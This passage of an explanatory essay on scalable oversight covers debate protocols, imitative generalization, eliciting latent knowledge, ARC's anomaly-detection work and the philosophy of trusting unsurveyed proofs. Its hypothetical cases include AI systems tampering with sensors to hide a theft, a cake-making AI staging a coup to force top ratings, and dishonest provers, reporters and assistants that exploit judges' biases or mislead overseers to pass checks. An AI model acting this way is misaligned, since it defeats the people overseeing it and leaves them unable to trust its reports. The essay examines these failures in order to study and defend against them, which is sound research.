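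Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that small scale isn't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't establish that, because all the models were weak and the debates shallow. It also departed from the protocol by training the estimator on answers to the subclaims, which developers wouldn't have in the intended use. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they never tested arguments with hidden flaws. The experiment still shows that a proof about ideal play doesn't guarantee successful training.

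*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

Neither the theorem nor Guan and Hou's experiment covers scoring a prior, so Irving's difficulty with z as a whole remains. The protocol might still help with small changes to z. If a change improves the fit to D by 1.1 units, the search should accept it when the new version is at least a third as plausible as the old one, which is a yes-or-no question. A prover might find several independent passages that bear on one changed sentence, but a change that affects thousands of passages would probably have no stable argument on either side.

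### When the judge believes something false

All these protocols end with a person judging a small claim, and people can be wrong about small claims too, as they were in the experiments with hidden stories and COVID-19 claims.

Charlie Steiner asked what happens in prover–estimator debate if people are biased, for example if they think pleasant claims are probable and unpleasant ones improbable. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it can pick ones that exploit the bias.

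Suppose the judge accepts anything that sounds scientific, and the prover supports a false conclusion with a false but scientific-sounding statement. If the estimator gives the statement 0%, the judge rules against him. If he gives it 100% but the conclusion 0%, he contradicts himself. He does best by predicting the judge's mistake from the start and giving the false conclusion 100%. The prover then earns as much as for a true answer.

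Irving replied that human bias would distort the result even if the protocol took no shortcuts and people checked every branch of the argument. He called bias a big issue and gave the example of people who evaluate safety research and love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. A judge who hopes imitative generalization will succeed may be lenient toward z for the same reason.

### Signs of trouble that an operator could measure

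Developers can keep some of D's labels out of the search and track how well people predict them using the current z. If the total score keeps rising but people's accuracy on those labels doesn't, the search is improving something other than z's usefulness.

Tracking the two parts of the score separately helps show why it is rising. If only the likelihood on D is rising, z may be memorizing D, or the assistants may be adding knowledge of their own. If only the prior is rising, z may be improving by getting simpler, or it may just be getting more persuasive. People can then examine the latest changes to find out which explanation is right.

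A random sample of D won't expose the white-pixels rule, because every husky in D stands on snow. Developers need some test questions that differ from D in the way D* does. For forecasts, they could fit z to the earlier years and test it on the latest year. For dogs, they could pay a breeder to label twenty photos of huskies on grass. They should save some of these questions for a single final test, because repeatedly adjusting z to pass a test eventually fits z to that test.

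Other measurements don't need labels from D*. Developers can compare the imitating model's score for z with a fresh verdict from the assisted judge, especially for the highest-scoring z so far. They can also give a second judge more time and different assistants. If z looks less plausible the longer people examine it, but earlier versions of z don't, the search has probably been exploiting quick judgments.

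An obfuscated argument may be recognizable in a debate because the honest debater is confident that its conclusion is wrong but has only slight, roughly equal doubts about each step. Developers can count how often this happens and treat the affected questions as unresolved. A dishonest debater can imitate this pattern, so it isn't proof that z is wrong.

Developers could also plant known errors in z and measure how many the assisted judge finds. Barnes argues that experiments on debate should test whether judges get the right answer with very high reliability, not whether they do significantly better than some baseline. That standard makes sense here because one missed error may be enough to mislabel the huskies in D*. But planted errors are probably easier to find than those that remain after a long search, so a good result would give only limited reassurance.

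With prover–estimator debate, developers can check the prover's average payoff against the payoff the theorem guarantees an honest prover, but this may take many debates. With ρ = 2 and ten splits, the guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, developers would need over four million debates to measure the average with a standard error of a tenth of the guaranteed payoff. They also couldn't tell from a low average whether the prover was lying or just had no stable argument for the truth.

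## When the world model lacks the judge's concepts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a way assisted judgment could fail even if the assistants are honest and competent, debate and amplification work as intended, and the search exploits nobody's mistakes. The world model that the search selects may predict extremely well but contain nothing that corresponds to what people want to ask about.

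They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to debate and amplification and come to think the most severe ones would remain even if both methods worked.

### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video in which a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake looks just as good to them as one in which the diamond is safe.

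The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. Developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Two different reporters do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the training cases include no such videos.

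Christiano and colleagues imagine that the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables (nodes) with arrows showing which depend directly on which. The person's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case because the reporter can search the points for the diamond.

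They reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show how a strategy could fail, but give little idea of how likely that is.

### Learning faster than people can follow

The human simulator gives wrong answers about events that people don't understand, so one strategy is to help people understand more. AI assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. People then use what they learned to label harder cases, which a reporter that imitates less informed people gets wrong.

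The counterexample is that gradient descent and people may need different amounts of resources to learn the same thing. Gradient descent found the predictor's net because it fits the data, whereas people have to understand each change they make to their own beliefs. For instance, training a future version of AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

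Suppose the vault's AI system exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. If people couldn't have learned this fact within the budget, they will say the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates these well-informed people will give the same answer, and will have made no mistakes in training.

A large enough budget might solve this, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe system, since developers might otherwise prefer the unsafe one. They accept that someone might show that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Without such a demonstration, it seems risky to rely on explanations keeping up with the model's predictions.

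### A world model with no diamond in it

Imitative generalization is meant to close this gap by having people adopt what gradient descent finds. It searches for the change z to the person's Bayes net that lets assisted people predict the video best. Ideally, people would learn about the transistors, keep their concepts of "diamond" and "robber", and be able to say whether a theft had occurred.

But the net that predicts best may lack those familiar nodes, a problem called an ontology mismatch. Suppose z consists of ten billion numbered variables and a rule for updating each one. It predicts the video almost perfectly, but no single variable stands for a diamond, and nobody knows which combination of them would.

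The judge's assistants can still carry out the calculation with this z and honestly tell her that the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal. She can judge the likelihood of anything the camera records, test z on new videos and check the arithmetic. But she can't tell whether the diamond is really there, and her assistants can't help with that unless they can justify, in steps she can check, a translation from the numbered variables to diamonds.

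Her sense of what is plausible also loses most of its value. She could reject the white-pixels rule because she knew what a dog was, but she has no expectations about variable 7,000,412. She could prefer shorter versions of z, as Scientist AI does, but then little in the human prior would be distinctively human. Accepting z would be close to accepting an instruction to run a black box.

If D includes people's answers about the diamond, z can also predict those answers as further observations. On D*, it may then predict what people would write after watching a misleading video, which would make it a human simulator.

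The judge could give a very low prior to any z that drops her concepts, but if dropping them improves the fit, enough data will outweigh that prior, as with the white-pixels rule. She could instead forbid any such z, but the predictions would be worse. Even with that ban, as Christiano and colleagues point out, z might keep a node and change its meaning, which could be worse because people might not notice. For example, a node labelled "diamond in the vault" might come to mean "the camera shows a diamond in the vault".

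### Whether the match would click into place

People may be able to understand z even if they could never have discovered it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe, with a renderer that shows us walking around in it. Working out the rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might find the right correspondence between its variables and everyday objects in a few years, and their understanding might then "click into place".

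This is a reasonable hope, because many tests could expose a wrong match. If a group of variables represents the diamond, it should change when someone carries the diamond across the room and stay the same when someone turns off the camera. But variables that represent what a well-informed observer believes about the diamond would pass the same tests whenever the observer knew the truth, and people can check the results only in those cases.

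Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognize the right match for any net they might be given, not just a claim that people probably would. The procedure could be far too slow to use, as long as a team of people, or a debate or amplification tree, could complete it with enough time. Without such a procedure, the judge and her assistants still have a model that predicts well but no trustworthy way to use it to answer questions about diamonds.

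The difficulty depends on the kind of mismatch. If people think in terms of solid objects and z represents atoms, translation should be relatively easy, but Christiano and colleagues think such a clean mismatch is unlikely. Another z might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, where z uses nothing a person would recognize as an abstraction. They offer no clear example and say that people may lack the language to describe one, which could be true but makes the worry hard to test.

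*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a mathematical way for an agent to keep its goals when it replaces its model of the world. A function φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. If a new state corresponds to "diamond safe" with probability 0.9 and "diamond gone" with probability 0.1, and the agent values these at 1 and 0, the new state is worth 0.9. The method chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, and ignores how the states are labelled. But a theft that leaves no trace on camera may behave most like no theft in the person's old model, so φ could match it to "diamond safe". Christiano and colleagues believe this method has counterexamples similar to those for their own proposals.

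*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. It assumes that the agents make the same predictions about what they observe. A judge wants z because it predicts things she can't, so she needs a further argument before relying on the guarantee.

### What the prize proposals added

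In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, including honorable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Many entrants suggested having AI assistants help people label data, or using debates to expose misleading answers. The Center replied that its counterexample already allows for this. Its human simulator imitates the limit of a process in which AI repeatedly helps people train better AI. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might always be right, but someone would have to show why.

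Other entrants proposed training the reporter on increasingly careful human judgments, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But if training covers ten levels of care, the reporter might learn to imitate judgments at the fiftieth level, which could still miss some kinds of tampering.

The proposal most relevant to imitative generalization is to reward the reporter for helping a person predict the rest of the video. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a screen showing a picture of it. A person told that the diamond is safe will predict the video correctly, while a person told that it is gone may expect to see an empty pedestal, so the false answer is more useful for prediction. Scoring z by how well people predict with it can likewise favour a z containing comforting falsehoods about anything the sensors miss.

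Barnes and Nate Thomas were among the winners of prizes for proposing to train a sequence of reporters alongside gradually more capable predictors. The reporter would start out honest and need only small updates to stay honest. A search for z could likewise start from familiar concepts and take small steps. But the Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might add a completely different way of predicting, with a tiny weight at first. The reporter would then need a new translation, which might be harder to learn than simulating a person.

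### Do large models share people's concepts?

Anthropic's word-swapping experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that language models use at least some human concepts in their reasoning. *Natural Latents* cites the large amount of human-interpretable structure in neural networks as evidence that concepts converge by default, at least to a large extent.

Two studies from 2026 find only partial agreement between models and people. One, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compares models with people's ratings of meaning and their brain responses to language, and finds a match on only some dimensions of meaning. The paper also cites earlier findings that models have trouble with the sensory and bodily aspects of concepts, and that training on images helps.

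*The Grounding Gap* (2026) examines how 21 models describe abstract concepts. The models' descriptions contain more word associations than people's do, and fewer references to feelings and internal states. The best model's average correlation with human responses was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between people. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, which is evidence against assuming that scale will remove the mismatch.

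But a model could describe justice in an unusual way and still represent the location of a diamond much as people do. Language models also learn from human writing, which makes them more likely to acquire human concepts than a z fitted to protein structures or camera footage. Given these results, the concepts of current language models seem likely to partly match human ones, but it remains unclear what concepts a far better predictor would use.

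### Explanations that no person needs to understand

The Alignment Research Center went on to look for explanations that a computer could check by formal rules. Christiano described an early plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and find an explanation of why the predictor expects to see it. They then test whether the same explanation applies to a new case.

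For example, the image may normally stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation fails. The judge only has to supply cases in which she is sure nobody tampered with anything, and she needn't know which variables represent atoms. The test might also flag harmless new events, such as a new way of securing the diamond, and somebody would have to sort these from thefts.

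The plan needs a way to score explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks, because a proof must allow for every possible interaction between their parts. It proposes explanations in which parts are presumed unrelated until someone points out a connection. An explanation's score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once it is given, both measured in bits, and a lower score is better.

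The worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 possible cases.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

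An OR gate gives "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes much of the surprise. The full pattern is that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true. For a neural network, gradient descent would search for the explanation with the lowest total surprise. People would have to trust the scoring rule much as they trust a proof checker, but unlike a proof, the explanation could turn out to be wrong if someone found more structure.

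The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for instance, how often the network causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that by random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials, while estimating each event's probability separately would need about three million in total. The method would help with failures too rare to show up in a sample of D*, provided the explanation correctly establishes that the events are independent.

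The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has algorithms that compete with random testing on some mathematical problems, including networks with random weights. Trained networks have much more structure, and one of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using such structure to improve an estimate.

Estimating how often the diamond gets stolen also requires a definition of "stolen" that the algorithm can apply to z. Anomaly detection was meant to avoid the need for such a definition, but the same researcher says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly set aside for now. He also says the Center has recently spent very little time on what its systems should be aligned to. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports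 a simpler experiment, which uses networks' internal features to flag unusual cases without formal explanations. Its detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was reliable on all.

Critics doubt the formal approach for other reasons. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* saw no strong evidence that assumptions about independence are the right foundation for explaining networks, and wanted more tests on real networks. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* asked how a search for explanations would reliably cover scheming that doesn't affect a network's performance, without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect it either.

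Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

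## Deciding whether the verdict is still the human's

Suppose the assisted judge accepts z, z contains the concepts she needs, and nobody has found a flaw in it. She has still read almost none of z, so the verdict may be her assistants' rather than hers. That would defeat the purpose of the human prior, because a person who approves whatever a network recommends is not checking the network.

### The argument that nothing is lost

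Christiano's defence is that the models judging z learn from a person's verdicts, not from the labels in D. That person therefore sets the standard z has to meet, however large z becomes.

He compared the assisted judge to a programming language and z to a program written in it. As with Scientist AI's prior, the choice of language affects which hypotheses start out probable. On this view, the person can shape z without reading it, because her concepts determine what z can express concisely. The models that imitate her substitute for an ideal judgment that would take too long to carry out.

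Charlie Steiner worried that a large z could contain patterns that influence these models but mean nothing to a reader. He thought some information would always get through this way, though developers could limit the amount. Christiano replied that z will stay readable, at least to an assisted person, because its only purpose is to help a person make predictions. That is true if the models imitate the person perfectly, but an imperfect model might respond to a pattern the person would ignore, and developers would have to notice this and retrain the model.

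Barnes argued that no prior is better than the best one an assisted person can come up with, because that person can adopt the network's prior if they think it is better. In theory, imitative generalization should therefore do at least as well as ordinary training.

Christiano wrote that his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the proposal as a whole was feasible, and that the approach might still fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

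### "Run this physics simulation, it's great"

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a z that a person could accept without understanding. They imagine developers training an AI system called Cakey to make cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it stages a coup and forces people to rate every cake a 10. To avoid this, developers could use imitative generalization to search for instructions that let an assisted person make equally good cakes, which would give people Cakey's skill without its goal.

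But the most helpful instructions might be "Run this physics simulation, it's great". The judge can understand that sentence, but all the useful knowledge is in the simulation, which may contain nothing she recognizes as a cake or a person. Christiano and colleagues would therefore need to translate the simulation into human concepts, which they believe is much of the difficulty of the whole plan. People with AI assistance could then score the futures the simulation predicts, and developers could train a new system on those scores.

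Such a z might score highest for the same reason that the best program in an awkward language might begin with an interpreter for a better language. The human prior penalizes z once for relying on a black box, and the simulation can then contain whatever its own prior favours.

Suppose the judge gives this z a log prior 1,000 units below the best readable z. If the simulation fits D better by 0.001 units per question, it makes up the difference after a million questions, and D may contain billions. Her likelihood judgments can't prevent this, because she has to assume that everything in z is true, including that the simulation is great.

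A farmer can sensibly plan around the weather forecast without examining the equations behind it, because she has seen many forecasts come true and finds out the next day whether it rained. A defender could argue that accepting a simulation is also good judgment if it predicts D better than any readable z. However, nobody finds out whether the simulation's answers on D* were right, and its record on D may not carry over, since a good record on huskies in snow is little guide to huskies on grass.

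### Adopting the network's prior on advice

Barnes assumes that an extra option can't leave a person worse off. Someone who can keep her own prior or adopt the network's will do at least as well as someone limited to either one, provided she chooses well. But she can't examine the network's prior directly, so she needs her assistants' advice to choose between them.

Suppose the network's prior is better than hers in 30% of subjects, and her assistants identify the better prior 90% of the time. Switching to the network's prior gains her one unit if it is better and loses her ten if it is worse, because nobody will notice the mistakes on D*. If she always follows the advice, she gains 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.27 units on average from good switches and loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.70 from bad ones, so she would do better to keep her own prior.

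If she knew these figures, she would ignore the advice and lose nothing, so Barnes's conclusion would hold. But if she thought the assistants were right 99% of the time, she would follow them expecting to gain about 0.23 units, and lose 0.43 instead. The option helps only if she knows how much to trust the advice on the particular question.

On Christiano's account, if the assistants' training has worked, their advice is what the human would have concluded after much more thought, so following it is a bit like following her own notes. This is probably the best argument that the verdict is still hers. But nobody has done that extra thinking, so nobody can check the advice against it. The assistants are also neural networks, and if they have kept some of the usual network prior, they may recommend that prior because they share it.

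A commenter on Christiano's post asked how anyone could use ordinary machine learning, whose prior may be malign, to learn a prior that people know is safe. The commenter argued that an agent able to influence the new prior would try to make it look safe to any inspection tool. The commenter could see the approach working only if the system is too stupid to fool the tools or the tools are good enough to verify that the prior is safe.

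Barnes's argument still holds if the assistants give the judge evidence she can check. They might show her 50 past cases in which people and networks made predictions under unfamiliar conditions and the answers later became known. If the networks did better in 45 of them, she has her own reason to prefer the network's prior for similar questions. But if the assistants only report that they have studied the network's prior and found it better, she is trusting one network because of another's report, which is the kind of trust Christiano wanted to replace.

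### Believing what nobody has surveyed

People accept many things they have never checked, and philosophers disagree about what justifies this. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something without having any evidence for it, if an expert does. His examples include his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. Experts depend on one another in the same way, since none of them has the time or competence to check everything. Hardwig considered a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind.

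On this view, the judge may be rational to accept z because her assistants vouch for it, but she is then relying on their evidence and their sense of what is plausible. Someone with a stalling car only needs the mechanic to be right, but the judge also needs to be independent of the network, because her role is to catch mistakes in what it rates as plausible.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepted that experts depend on one another but rejected Hardwig's claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence. Almassi argued that if a scientist gets no evidence from a colleague's word, she has none to offer a layperson who relies on her. Most philosophers count testimony as evidence.

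If an assistant's word is evidence, the judge can reasonably think better of z when an assistant vouches for it. But the human prior is meant to be her opinion before she sees how well z fits D. Suppose an assistant has learned from D and favours the white-pixels rule because it fits the photographs 8 units better than the wolf-like-dog rule does. If the judge raises her log prior for the white-pixels rule by 8 units on this advice, the score counts the same photographs twice, and the wolf-like-dog rule's lead falls from 12 units to 4.

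Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes a way for trust to provide justification and knowledge. If he is right, a judge who trusts reliable assistants may know that z is sound without having examined it. This doesn't help her decide whether to trust them, because unreliable assistants could look the same to her.

Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts. The judge has a similar role, because developers train the assistants to imitate her. If she defers to them, each generation of assistants copies verdicts that she took from the previous one, and it is possible that nobody ever judged z.

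Mathematics is a closer comparison, because mathematicians have accepted a proof that nobody could read in full. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved it in 1976, wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* explains that the proof has more than a thousand subcases, which people can't in practice construct without computer programs.

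The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, meaning they can read it through and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed this one, so accepting the theorem depended partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable. Tymoczko compared this to trusting Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician who first gives proofs people can follow and later announces results whose proofs are too long to write out. Assistants with a good record on short passages are in Simon's position when they vouch for all of z. The judge may have good reason to believe them, but she hasn't surveyed z.

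Tyler Burge gave a more generous account in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. They don't first need evidence that the source is reliable, so their knowledge of a theorem learned from a computer need not be empirical. On this account, the judge could believe her assistants by default, but she has reasons for doubt because the search for z favours whatever she and they overrate. The four-colour proof didn't raise this problem, since nobody had selected it from millions of candidates for how convincing it looked.

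Some people accepted the four-colour proof because of what they knew about its authors. In *the four color theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote that he tended to believe the proof, though he had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty in claiming only "the last 20 percent" of the work. Lipton also noted that the proof had contained several errors that someone had to fix. The judge has no such personal knowledge of her AI assistants.

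Mathematicians later came to rely less on trust by writing the doubtful parts in a formal language and checking them with a program that people can survey. An earlier suggestion was to divide the proof among many readers, each surveying one portion. These methods suit a proof because its rules are exact and readers can check its cases separately. But the plausibility of z depends on how its parts fit together, and a program has no exact rules for checking it.

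### Testing where a verdict comes from

Developers can investigate whether the judge is endorsing z by finding out what changes her verdict. For example, they could plant known falsehoods in a copy of z and instruct the assistants to vouch for half of them and object to the rest. They would do the same with true statements. The table shows invented results for how often the judge accepts each kind of statement.

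| | Assistants vouch for it | Assistants object to it |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 95% | 30% |
| Planted falsehood | 80% | 10% |

On average, the assistants' advice changes her acceptance rate by about 68 percentage points, while the truth of the statement changes it by 18. Following the advice may be reasonable if the assistants are usually right, but with results like these, the "human prior" would mostly be the assistants' opinion.

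Changing the assistants can give a rough idea of how many errors remain. Suppose a judge finds 40 errors in z, a second judge with different assistants finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first judge found 12 of the second judge's 30, or 40%. If the lists are independent, her 40 errors are also about 40% of the total, so z contains about 100. The judges have found 58 between them, which leaves about 42. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way.

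If both sets of assistants tended to miss the same errors, this estimate would be too low. If 24 errors were on both lists, the estimate would be 50 errors in total, with only four left to find. The true total could still be 100 or 1,000, because neither judge learns about errors that both sets of assistants miss.

Christiano and colleagues suggest another way to use different models in their diamond example. Developers would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as a problem if any of them reported tampering. A warning from a minority of reporters matters because a reporter that imitates people would probably give the reassuring answer. This reasoning fails if developers have trained any reporter to sound alarming or to disagree for the sake of variety. False alarms would also add up, since ten reporters that each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless plans will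 together flag about 40% of them.

Developers should also test the assistants on readable passages. The judge gives a verdict on each passage before hearing any advice, and another with her assistants' help. Suppose her two verdicts differ on 20 of 200 passages. She then reviews those 20 with the sources and as much time as she wants. If she sides with the assisted verdict in 17 cases, the assistants probably helped her see what she would have seen with more time. If she sides with it in only five, they talked her out of sound judgments. Good results wouldn't prove that the assistants behave as well on the rest of z, where she has no opinion of her own to compare with theirs.

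For the rest of z, developers can record what she read, who chose it, what she checked and what she took on an assistant's word. Suppose she accepted a volume on northern breeds because of twelve claims. She read the support for four, tested three with photographs and took five on an assistant's word. Another person could examine those five, or see whether the verdict still holds without them. She may also later remember a summary as something she read herself, and the record would show the mistake.

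Agreement with the human's unassisted opinion isn't always a good sign, because an assistant may just tell her what she would have thought anyway. The human simulator does this in the diamond example, and Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for strange correlations in its answers. They imagine that the vault's actions have a property that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory.

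When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't know what X does, so when the diamond looks safe, they think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore gives each a 25% chance but gives both together only a 0.5% chance, compared with about 6% if they were independent. An honest reporter would give 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and 0.5% for both, which is consistent with the two being independent.

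The human simulator's negative correlation suggests that its answers come from a model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always pass consistency checks. In this example, it could add correlations in the opposite direction and look even more consistent than an honest reporter.

### The limits of a clean sample

Random sampling requires less trust in the assistants, because ordinary software can choose the statements and the judge can assess them without the assistants' help. Suppose z contains a million statements, and she reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds them all true. If a share p of the million were false, the chance of finding no false statements in the sample would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so she can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the statements are false.

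That still allows 1,000 false statements. If only one false statement is decisive, such as the label on the snow detector, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. The table shows how this changes with larger samples, assuming one minute per statement.

| Statements read, all true | False statements that could remain (95% confidence) | Chance of having caught a single decisive one | Reading time |
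|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | About 100 | 3% | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | About 8 | 30% | 5,000 hours |

For a 95% chance of catching the decisive statement, she would have to read 950,000 statements, which would take nearly eight working years. Even these figures assume that she recognizes every false statement she reads without seeing the rest of z. If she would miss one in ten, then after finding none in a sample of 3,000, she could rule out only more than about 1,100 false statements in z, instead of more than 1,000.

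Her assistants could save her most of this work by ranking the statements according to how much the answers on D* depend on them. If the decisive statement is in the top 10,000, she can reach it within about 170 hours of reading. But she would have to trust the ranking. If the assistants put the snow detector's label just below the cutoff, she could read 10,000 true statements, accept z, and still get the wrong answer for every husky on grass.
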